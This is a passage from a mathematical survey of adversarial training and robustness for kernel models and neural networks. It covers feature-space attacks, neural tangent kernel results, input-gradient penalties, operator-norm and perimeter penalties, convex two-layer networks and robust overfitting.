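Small input changes grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{2\gamma}$ in feature space, so a narrow kernel, with large $\gamma$, gives less protection for the same feature budget. With $\gamma=100$, an input change of $0.1$ moves the features by $1.12$. The distance between two feature vectors never exceeds $\sqrt2$, so a shared budget of $\sqrt2$ allows any change to a single training input.

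For the quadratic kernel, the size of the feature change depends on the starting point. Moving the input from $1$ to $1.1$ changes the features by $0.25$, while moving it from $10$ to $10.1$ changes them by $2.0$.

### Feature changes that no input produces

An adversary that changes feature vectors is stronger than one that changes inputs, because it can reach vectors that no input produces. With the quadratic features, it can raise the third feature from $1$ to $1.1$ and leave the second at $\sqrt2$, but no input $x$ satisfies both $\sqrt2\,x = \sqrt2$ and $x^2 = 1.1$. With a Gaussian kernel, every input has a feature vector of length 1, but the ball around such a vector also contains vectors of other lengths.

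In an appendix, Xu and colleagues claim that, for kernels that depend only on distance and decrease with it, an adversary who changes the input is as strong as one who changes the feature vector. This is false. For the Gaussian kernel with $\gamma=1$ and $w=-\Phi(x)$, the prediction at $x$ is $-1$, its lowest value anywhere. Changing the input by $0.1$ raises the prediction only to $-0.990$, while a feature change of the corresponding size, $0.141$, raises it to $-0.859$. For an input change of $1$, the predictions are $-0.368$ and $0.124$, so only the feature attack changes the sign. The proof wrongly assumes that every point of the feature space is a limit of feature vectors of inputs, when reaching every point also requires linear combinations of those vectors.

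### Adversarial training in feature space

For nonlinear models, finding the worst input change is generally intractable. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, avoid the problem by letting the adversary change the features of each example by up to $\delta$. The one-point formula then applies, and training minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(|y_i-f(x_i)|+\delta\|f\|\big)^2,$$

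where $f(x)=\Phi(x)\cdot w$ and $\|f\|$ is the norm of $w$. This is an upper bound on the loss under every input attack that moves the features by at most $\delta$.

For the Gaussian kernel, the bound covers input changes up to $\sqrt{\ln(2/(2-\delta^2))/\gamma}$. Ribeiro and colleagues print $\delta$ instead of $\delta^2$, which overstates the radius when $\delta$ is below 1. For $\delta=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$, the correct radius is $0.07$, but their formula gives $0.23$.

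The algorithm is the repeated ridge regression used for linear adversarial training, with one penalty on $\|f\|^2$ instead of a separate penalty for each weight. It usually converges in a few rounds, and each round takes time proportional to $n^3$.

As in the linear case, the radius $\delta$ can be chosen without knowing the noise level. Let $\sigma$ be the size of the noise, $R$ the norm of the true function and $g$ a measure of how well a function of norm 1 can match the noise, which is about $1/\sqrt n$ for a Gaussian kernel. The error is the average squared distance from the true function at the training inputs. Adversarial training with $\delta=g$ has an error bound of $32\sigma Rg+16R^2g^2$. Kernel ridge regression has a bound of $8\sigma Rg$ if its penalty is tuned to $\sigma/R$, and $2g(\sigma+R)^2$ if the penalty is $g$.

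With $R=1$ and 10,000 examples, a noise level of $0.01$ gives an error bound of $0.005$ for adversarial training and $0.020$ for untuned ridge regression. At a noise level of $0.1$, the bounds are $0.034$ and $0.024$, so ridge regression has the smaller one. The theorem shows that the error shrinks in the right proportion to the noise, but it guarantees an advantage only when the noise is very small or very large. A faster rate requires a smaller radius, which again depends on $\sigma/R$.

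In experiments on clean data, the default radius performed about as well as ridge regression tuned by cross-validation. On the abalone data, the fractions of variance explained were as follows.

| Training method | No attack | Euclidean attack, 0.1 | Maximum-norm attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature attacks, default radius | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
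| Feature attacks, radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Euclidean input attacks | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |

Training on feature attacks gave more protection against input attacks than training on input attacks did. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that this is because the feature problem is easier to optimize. The comparison is inconclusive, because they give the training radius for input attacks as $0.05$ in one place and $0.1$ in another. The model trained on input attacks is also barely more robust than ridge regression, which suggests that its training achieved little.

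A model can also combine several kernels, with a separate limit of $\delta$ on the change in each kernel's features. The penalty inside the loss then becomes $\delta\sum_j\|f_j\|$, where $f_j$ is the part of the prediction that uses kernel $j$. This penalty can remove a kernel entirely, just as a penalty on the sum of absolute weights can set individual weights to zero.

### Random features and input attacks

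In at least one case, an input attack on a nonlinear model also reduces to a norm inside the loss. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, study a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units. The first-layer weights $w_l$ are random directions of length 1 that never change, and training chooses only the output weights $\theta_l$ in

$$f(x)=\sum_{l=1}^N\theta_l\,\sigma(w_l\cdot x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\max(z,0)-\tfrac1{\sqrt{2\pi}} .$$

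The true output is a linear function of a $d$-dimensional Gaussian input plus noise, and $N$, $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. The attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon$.

Each unit is linear on either side of zero. An attack of fixed length can move only a few of the many units far enough to cross zero, and the effect of those few becomes negligible. The model therefore behaves as if it were linear around each input, and the worst-case error is approximately

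$$|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon\,\Big\|\sum_{l:\,w_l\cdot x>0}\theta_lw_l\Big\|_2 .$$

The norm is the length of the gradient of $f$ at $x$. It depends on the input, because the active units do, but Hassani and Javanmard prove that it is nearly the same for almost all examples. If each unit were active independently with probability $\tfrac12$, the average of its square would be

$$\tfrac14\Big\|\sum_l\theta_lw_l\Big\|_2^2+\tfrac14\sum_l\theta_l^2 .$$

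The first term measures the slope of the model's linear part, and the second penalizes large output weights even when their linear effects cancel. Replacing the gradient length with this kind of fixed norm gives a loss of the same form as in linear adversarial training. Hassani and Javanmard then replace the nonlinear features with Gaussian ones of the same covariance and use the convex Gaussian min-max theorem to compute the exact robust risk from five scalars. Simulations with 100 inputs and 300 examples match the formula.

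Without an attack, the risk is lowest at infinite width. Under attack, adding units usually increases the robust risk. With three examples per input, a radius of at least 1 and true weights of norm 1, the robust risk rises with the number of units, peaks when there are more units than examples, and then falls. It stays above the risk of always predicting zero at every width. At a radius of $0.1$ and 100 or 1,000 examples per input, the robust risk can increase over the whole range of widths.

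The true function is linear, so extra units cannot improve the approximation as much as they might for a more complicated function. Still, the width in this model can vary separately from the number of inputs, which is not possible in a linear model.

### Very wide networks

Even when training adjusts every weight, a network can behave as if its features were fixed. If the layers are very wide, each weight has to move only slightly to fit the data. The network then stays close to its first-order expansion around the initial weights $\theta_0$,

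$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

which is linear in the fixed features $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$. Their inner product is the neural tangent kernel, and researchers call this regime lazy training.

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, analyze such networks without adversarial training. They use a bound on the difference between the network and the kernel model that shrinks roughly like $m^{-1/12}$, where $m$ is the width, so halving the bound requires a network about 4,096 times as wide.

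They measure robust risk as the expected largest squared difference between the prediction at the attacked input and the true function at the original one. Even the true function therefore has a positive risk when it varies near the input. With $d$ inputs in the unit cube, a true function of smoothness $s$ (roughly, the number of derivatives it has) and an attack radius of $r$, the best rate any method can guarantee is

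$$r^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-2s/(2s+d)} .$$

Wide networks reach this rate if $s>d/2$ and training stops at the right time. After training for time $t$, the network has fitted a fraction $1-e^{-t\mu/n}$ of each pattern in the outputs, where $\mu$ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. Smooth patterns have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first, and stopping at a time of order $n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$ leaves most of the noise unfitted. The stopping time does not depend on the attack radius but does depend on $s$, which is usually unknown.

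### What it costs to fit noisy data exactly

If training continues, the network approaches the exact fit with the smallest norm. The limit that Peng and Yang proved for exact fits to noisy data extends to every method whose error on each training example is at most a tolerance $\tau$. The best guaranteed robust risk then has the rate above, with a slightly different measure of smoothness, plus the average over inputs $x$ of

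$$\mathbb E\max_{i\,:\,\|x_i-x\|\le r}\ \max(0,\,|\xi_i|-\tau)^2,$$

where $\xi_i$ is the noise in output $i$.

This extra error is negligible if $\tau$ is at least a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{\ln n}$, because such a tolerance exceeds nearly all the noise. For example, the largest of 10,000 Gaussian noise values with variance 1 is typically about 4. If $\tau$ stays bounded as the data grow, the extra error is of order $nr^d$ when few training inputs are within the adversary's reach. It stops shrinking when about one is within reach. When many are, it grows like $\ln(nr^d)$, and the method does worse than always predicting zero.

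Peng and Yang apply this to deep networks of any architecture, provided that the average squared training error is at most a constant times the noise variance divided by $n$. This condition is strict because it limits the total squared error over all $n$ examples to a constant times the noise variance.

The number of inputs also matters. If the examples are spread evenly over the unit cube and the attacker can change each input by $r$, about $n(2r)^d$ training examples are within reach. With a million examples, that number reaches 1 at $r=0.0005$ for two inputs, $0.13$ for ten and $0.44$ for 100. The result therefore has little bearing on imperceptible changes to images, unless the images lie near a surface of much lower dimension.

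Hou and colleagues prove that the robust risk of the smallest-norm fit also grows at least as fast as $\ln(nr^d)$, up to a constant factor, as $nr^d$ grows without limit. The same holds for networks that have not quite reached the exact fit, provided they train for a time of at least $n^{1+6/d}$. This threshold comes from the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which is proportional to the smallest distance between two training inputs. With one-dimensional inputs and 1,000 examples, the best stopping time can be as low as about 100, while the theorem applies only from $10^{21}$. In their simulations, the risk starts to rise much earlier than the theorem requires.

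The result also limits what adversarial training in feature space can achieve. When the radius is positive but below the interpolation threshold, adversarial training returns the smallest-norm exact fit, so it gives no protection against this growth.

Hou and colleagues prove the same growth for a kernel that Haas and colleagues designed in 2023 by adding a small, very narrow spike to the neural tangent kernel. Without an attack, the new kernel's exact fit to the training data approaches a smooth true function as the data grow.

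Peng and Yang's simulations show the same contrast. They used 80 examples of a cubic function on $[-2,2]$ with noise variance $0.5$. A local polynomial estimator that did not fit the noise had a median error of $0.072$ without an attack and $0.158$ under attacks of radius $0.05$. A version that fitted the data exactly had median errors of $0.093$ without an attack and $0.827$ under the same attacks.

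Hou and colleagues also tried to repair overfitted models by averaging predictions over randomly perturbed inputs, after discarding the most extreme ones. This kept the robust risk stable with one input but worked poorly with five inputs and on the diabetes data.

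## Neural networks that learn their features

A network with fixed features is a linear model in those features, but most neural networks learn their features during training. In a linear model, the input change of a given size that moves the prediction most is the same for every input apart from its sign, so one norm of the weights determines how far the prediction can move at any input. In a network that learns its features, the change that moves the prediction most varies from input to input.

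For the network $f(x)=\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_2)$ under Euclidean attacks, the perturbation that raises the output most depends on both the input and the attack radius $\delta$. At $(1,-1)$ only the first unit is active, so a small attack does best by increasing $x_1$, whereas at $(-1,1)$ it has to increase $x_2$. Increasing $x_1$ by $\delta$ from $(1,-1)$ raises the output by $\delta$. Once $\delta$ exceeds about $2.41$, it is better to increase both coordinates equally, which activates the second unit and raises the output by $\sqrt2\,\delta-1$. The largest rise is therefore not proportional to the radius, as it would be if it were the radius times a norm of the weights.

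Large networks have millions of such units, so adversarial training only approximates the worst change, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). This method takes several small steps in the direction that increases the loss and moves the input back into the permitted ball whenever a step leaves it. The resulting attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and each step takes roughly as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

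### The first-order approximation

For small attacks, a linear approximation of the loss $L$ around the input makes the problem solvable again:

$$\max_{\|d\|\le\delta}L(x+d)\ \approx\ L(x)+\max_{\|d\|\le\delta}\nabla_xL(x)\cdot d\ =\ L(x)+\delta\,\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_* .$$

The worst-case loss is roughly the loss plus the radius times the dual norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. This follows from approximating the loss as linear in the input and applying the definition of the dual norm. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived this penalty from the min-max problem. For maximum-norm attacks, the fast gradient sign method uses the perturbation that is worst under the linear approximation.

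With a linear model and the absolute error, the gradient is $b$ or $-b$ wherever the residual is not zero, and the approximation equals the one-point formula. With the squared loss, the approximation keeps the cross term $2\delta|r|\,\|b\|_*$ but omits $\delta^2\|b\|_*^2$. The missing term can matter. For a single example with input $1$, output $1$ and radius $1$, the true worst-case loss is $1$ for every weight $b$ between $0$ and $1$, while the approximation gives $1-b^2$. Minimizing the approximation therefore gives $b=1$, where the approximate loss is zero but the true loss is still $1$. The one-point formula gives an easy exact solution for linear regression with a single output, although Lyu and colleagues wrote that even linear regression seemed to have none.

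In a network, the gradient at an input can fail to show that a small perturbation would change the output. Let $f(x)=\max(0,x-1)$, and suppose an attacker can move the input $0$ by up to $2$. The gradient at $0$ is zero, so the linear approximation predicts no change, yet moving the input to $2$ raises the output from $0$ to $1$. A gradient penalty is also zero at this input, and an attacker who follows the gradient never moves. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes many proposed defenses that seemed robust only because their gradients were uninformative, and that failed against stronger attacks. Researchers now commonly test with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, not all of which use gradients.

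If the gradient of the loss changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, the first-order approximation is off by at most $M\delta^2/2$ at radius $\delta$. No finite $M$ exists when the loss has a kink, as $\max(0,x-1)$ does at $x=1$. Replacing this function with the smooth function $\log(1+e^{x-1})$ gives a gradient of $0.27$ at $0$, so the approximation predicts a rise of $0.54$ at radius $2$. The actual rise is $1$, so the prediction is still too low, but the gradient at $0$ is no longer zero, so penalizing it can have an effect.

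### Gradient penalties in place of adversarial training

In 1991, Drucker and LeCun proposed penalizing the input gradient to improve predictions on new data. They called the method double backpropagation because training has to differentiate the loss twice. Lyu and colleagues also judged their version partly by its accuracy on unaltered images, and reported the best result on MNIST digits among methods that did not enlarge the training set.

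Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, compared the gradient penalty with adversarial training. To first order, minimizing the average of the clean and attacked losses is the same as adding the penalty to the clean loss with a coefficient of $\delta/2$. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, using gradient penalties, one-step attacks and PGD at many strengths. Penalties and one-step attacks gave almost identical results, and all the methods reached the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. But the test attack changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, which is small enough that a first-order approximation should work.

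The same paper explains why ordinary networks have large input gradients. Designers usually draw the initial weights of a unit with $p$ inputs at random with variance proportional to $1/p$, which keeps the signal at the same scale from layer to layer. For a single linear unit with variance $1/p$, the absolute values of the weights add up to about $0.8\sqrt p$. Changing every input value by $0.005$ can therefore move the output by $0.22$ for a small CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and by $1.55$ for a typical photograph used with larger networks, which has 150,528. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the $\sqrt p$ growth holds at initialization for a wide class of networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs, which compute $\max(0,z)$), almost regardless of architecture. The proof does not cover trained weights, but in experiments on enlarged CIFAR-10 images the growth persisted after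 training, and only strong PGD training removed it.

Reports conflicted on whether the penalty works at scale. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay, 2019) estimated the penalty with finite differences to avoid the second differentiation. Training on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, then took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, and the paper called the results competitive with adversarial training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) stated that no earlier gradient penalty had been competitive on ImageNet. Its own comparison used a Swin transformer, a modern image network, and started every run from a pretrained model. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly under maximum-norm attacks from AutoAttack.

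| Training | No attack | Radius 1/255 | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial training, 3 PGD steps | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

Training with the penalty took 63% of the computing time of adversarial training and used no attacked images. The penalty falls further behind adversarial training as the radius grows, which is consistent with its being a first-order approximation. The gaps at the two smaller radii may understate the difference, since the adversarially trained network was trained only against attacks of radius $4/255$.

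Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the success to smooth activation functions. They compared a ResNet-50, an older network that uses ReLUs, with a version that replaced the ReLUs with a smooth function. Under the same penalty and training recipe, the ReLU version lost much of its clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness, while the smooth version performed very close to adversarial training.

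A newer experiment suggests that results for one attack norm may not hold for another. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) uses MNIST to test a penalty that needs no derivative with respect to the input. The penalty matched 40-step adversarial training under a Euclidean attack, but trailed multi-step training by 35 percentage points under a maximum-norm attack of radius $0.15$. Penalties designed for the two norms had been interchangeable at the tiny radius that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used.

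### Several outputs and the operator norm

A classifier with many classes has one output score, or logit, for each class. The matrix $J(x)$ of derivatives of all logits with respect to the input describes how they respond to small changes. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, connect training under attack to the operator norm of this matrix,

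$$\|J(x)\|_{p,q}=\max_{\|v\|_p\le1}\|J(x)\,v\|_q ,$$

where the $p$-norm limits the attack and the $q$-norm measures the change in the logits. With a single output, it is the dual norm of the output's gradient.

A ReLU network is linear on each region of inputs where no unit switches on or off. If the whole attack ball lies inside one such region, an attack $d$ changes the logits by exactly $J(x)d$, so the largest possible change is $\delta\|J(x)\|_{p,q}$ by the definition of the norm. Roth and colleagues add that the iterative attack, PGD, computes the same quantity. As its step size grows without limit, PGD becomes the power method, a standard procedure for finding the direction a matrix stretches most.

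Suppose the logits are $3x_1$ and $x_2$, so the network can stretch a perturbation's Euclidean norm by a factor of at most 3. An attack that first tries to change the logits in the direction $(0.1,\,1)$ finds a perturbation stretched by a factor of $1.29$ after one step, $2.83$ after two and $3.00$ after three. One gradient can therefore be a poor guide to the worst attack when there are several outputs. Roth and colleagues use this to explain why gradient penalties and one-step attacks protect poorly against iterative attacks. The ImageNet results show that the shortfall can be small in a smooth network.

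The theorem covers adversarial training whose objective is the ordinary loss on the clean input plus a term for the distance between the clean and attacked logits. Standard adversarial training instead minimizes the classification loss on the attacked input. The theorem also requires the attack ball to stay inside one linear region, though Roth and colleagues found that in trained networks $J(x)$ was roughly constant over the whole ball used in training, partly because adversarial training enlarged the linear regions around the data.

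On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the operator-norm penalty were as robust under 10-step attacks as adversarially trained networks when the penalty's strength was set so that the two methods had equal clean accuracy. An older penalty on the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix barely helped. The product of those values bounds how much the network can stretch a perturbation at any possible input, so sharp transitions between classes can make it large even if the network is flat near the data. The operator-norm penalty takes as much computation as PGD, so it is more useful for explaining adversarial training than for replacing it. Unlike $\|b\|_*$ in a linear model, the penalty also varies from input to input.

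### A perimeter penalty when any classifier is allowed

An exact result returns if the restriction to networks is dropped altogether. With two classes, a classifier is a set $A$ of inputs that receive the label 1, while all other inputs receive the label 0. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, prove that for every such set

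$$\text{error under attack}=\text{error}+P\big(y=0,\ x\notin A,\ \operatorname{dist}(x,A)<\delta\big)+P\big(y=1,\ x\in A,\ \operatorname{dist}(x,A^c)<\delta\big),$$

where $A^c$ is the set of inputs outside $A$. The attacker may move an input by any distance less than $\delta$. The added terms are the boundary error that Tanner and colleagues computed for linear classifiers, so the decomposition itself is simple. Bungert and colleagues show that the added terms behave like a perimeter.

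Suppose a single feature is spread evenly from $-1$ to $1$, positive inputs have the label 1, and $\delta=0.1$. A threshold at zero makes no ordinary errors, and an attacker can flip the classification of the 10% of inputs closest to it. If the classifier also assigns the label 1 to a narrow interval of width $w$ around $-0.5$, the ordinary error rises by only $w/2$, but the boundary error rises by another 10% however narrow the interval is. Like a perimeter, the boundary error grows with each extra piece of boundary. The increase depends on how many examples lie nearby, so a boundary through an empty region adds nothing.

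This structure makes the problem convex. One can replace the set with a function $u$ that takes values between 0 and 1, and the perimeter with a total variation that measures how much $u$ changes within distance $\delta$ of the data. Cutting an optimal $u$ at a threshold gives an optimal classifier. Under technical conditions, Bungert and colleagues prove that a solution exists. For Euclidean attacks, some solution has a boundary without corners, even if the best classifier without an attack has a ragged one. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) shows that, under certain conditions, the solutions approach the classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter among those with the lowest ordinary error as the radius shrinks to zero.

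The theorem applies to the error rate in two-class problems, whereas networks are usually trained on a smooth loss. It also allows $A$ to be almost any set, but a given architecture cannot represent every set. On a finite training sample, the identity often does not determine a unique classifier. With a positive example at $1$, a negative one at $-1$ and a radius of $0.25$, every threshold between $-0.75$ and $0.75$ has zero error under attack. The position of the boundary then depends on the model and the training algorithm.

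*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) nevertheless reports that networks trained with a total-variation penalty were about as robust as adversarially trained ones. Both had sparser input gradients than ordinarily trained networks. On the Hoyer scale, which runs from 0 for equal entries to 1 for a single nonzero entry, the gradients scored $0.22$ with the penalty, $0.20$ with adversarial training and $0.12$ with ordinary training. Adding weight decay, the ridge penalty applied to a network's weights, to ordinary training left the score unchanged.

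### Two-layer networks as convex problems

Pilanci and Ergen showed in 2020 that training a sufficiently wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and a squared-weight penalty is equivalent to solving a convex problem with a norm penalty. Each unit is on for some training examples and off for the others, and the convex problem has a separate pair of weight vectors for every possible on/off pattern. For a fixed pattern, the network is linear in these vectors. The squared-weight penalty becomes a sum of the vectors' lengths, which can remove whole units, much as the lasso removes features.

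*Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) extends the method to adversarial training. Let $\theta_k$ be the sum of the weight vectors that are active on example $k$, each with the sign of its output weight. This is the weight vector of the linear function that the network computes around that example. Leaving out the weight penalty, the objective is

$$\frac1n\sum_k\max\big(0,\ 1-y_k\,(x_k\cdot\theta_k)+\delta\|\theta_k\|_*\big),$$

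the worst-case hinge loss of a linear classifier, but with different weights for each example. The formula holds only if no unit switches inside an attack ball. The program therefore requires $|x_k\cdot v|\ge\delta\|v\|_*$ for every example $k$ and every weight vector $v$, with the sign that its pattern prescribes.

That requirement makes the program conservative. A network whose units switch inside an attack ball might have a lower worst-case loss, but the program excludes it. If the attacker can push even one training input past zero, the only weights the program permits without a constant term are zero.

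A second obstacle is that the number of patterns grows exponentially with the rank of the data. A hundred examples allow about 200 patterns with two features and about four trillion with ten. Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, sample a few thousand patterns and replace the constraints with a penalty for violating them. This works well in their experiments but no longer guarantees reaching the global optimum.

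Kuelbs and colleagues also prove an exact result for a different activation function, $0.09z^2+0.5z+0.47$, which approximates a ReLU. The network's output is then a quadratic function of its input. Finding the worst input perturbation of bounded Euclidean norm is therefore a problem with an exact convex dual, the tool that El Ghaoui and Lebret used for structured noise. This dual leads to a semidefinite program with the same optimal value as adversarial training, provided the network has enough units. For $p$ features, $2(p+1)$ units are always enough.

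On a small breast cancer data set, the network from this program classified 76% of test cases correctly under a one-step maximum-norm attack of size $0.9$, compared with 15% for a network from the non-adversarial convex program. The exact program uses two matrices with $p+1$ rows and columns, each with about 4.7 million unknowns for CIFAR-10 images. For images, Kuelbs and colleagues therefore used an approximate version of the program to retrain only the last two layers of a deep network. The retrained network was more robust than the same network trained with sharpness-aware minimization, but that method does not train on attacked images.

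### Robustness that declines during training

The linear theorems compare two objectives at the same weights, so they do not describe how robustness changes during training. In robust overfitting, the error under attack on new data rises late in training although the training loss is still low or falling. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed this in their CIFAR-10 networks. After the training loss reached its minimum, further training could still improve accuracy on unaltered test images, but it severely damaged robustness, which stopping early preserved.

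Their measurements suggest a cause. As training went on, the input gradients shrank at the training images and grew at the test images. A linear model's predictions have the same gradient $b$ at every input, so the model is equally flat everywhere, whereas a network can become flat around its training examples without becoming flat elsewhere.

Long training can also make linear classifiers less robust, but in the experiments of Donhauser and colleagues, their error on unaltered data also rose. In the networks, the last gains in accuracy on unaltered data came with much larger gradients.

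One-step adversarial training can also fail in networks in a way that it cannot in linear models. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that training on the fast gradient sign attack breaks down unless random noise is added to the input before the attack. For a linear classifier, the attack's single step finds the worst change of a given size in the maximum norm. Training a network can alter the function so that this step no longer points toward the worst attack.

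A linear classifier's input gradient is the same for every image, apart from its scale and sign. In robust networks, the input gradient resembles the input image and concentrates on the edges of objects. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained networks to have gradients concentrated on image edges, without penalizing gradient size, and robustness improved significantly.
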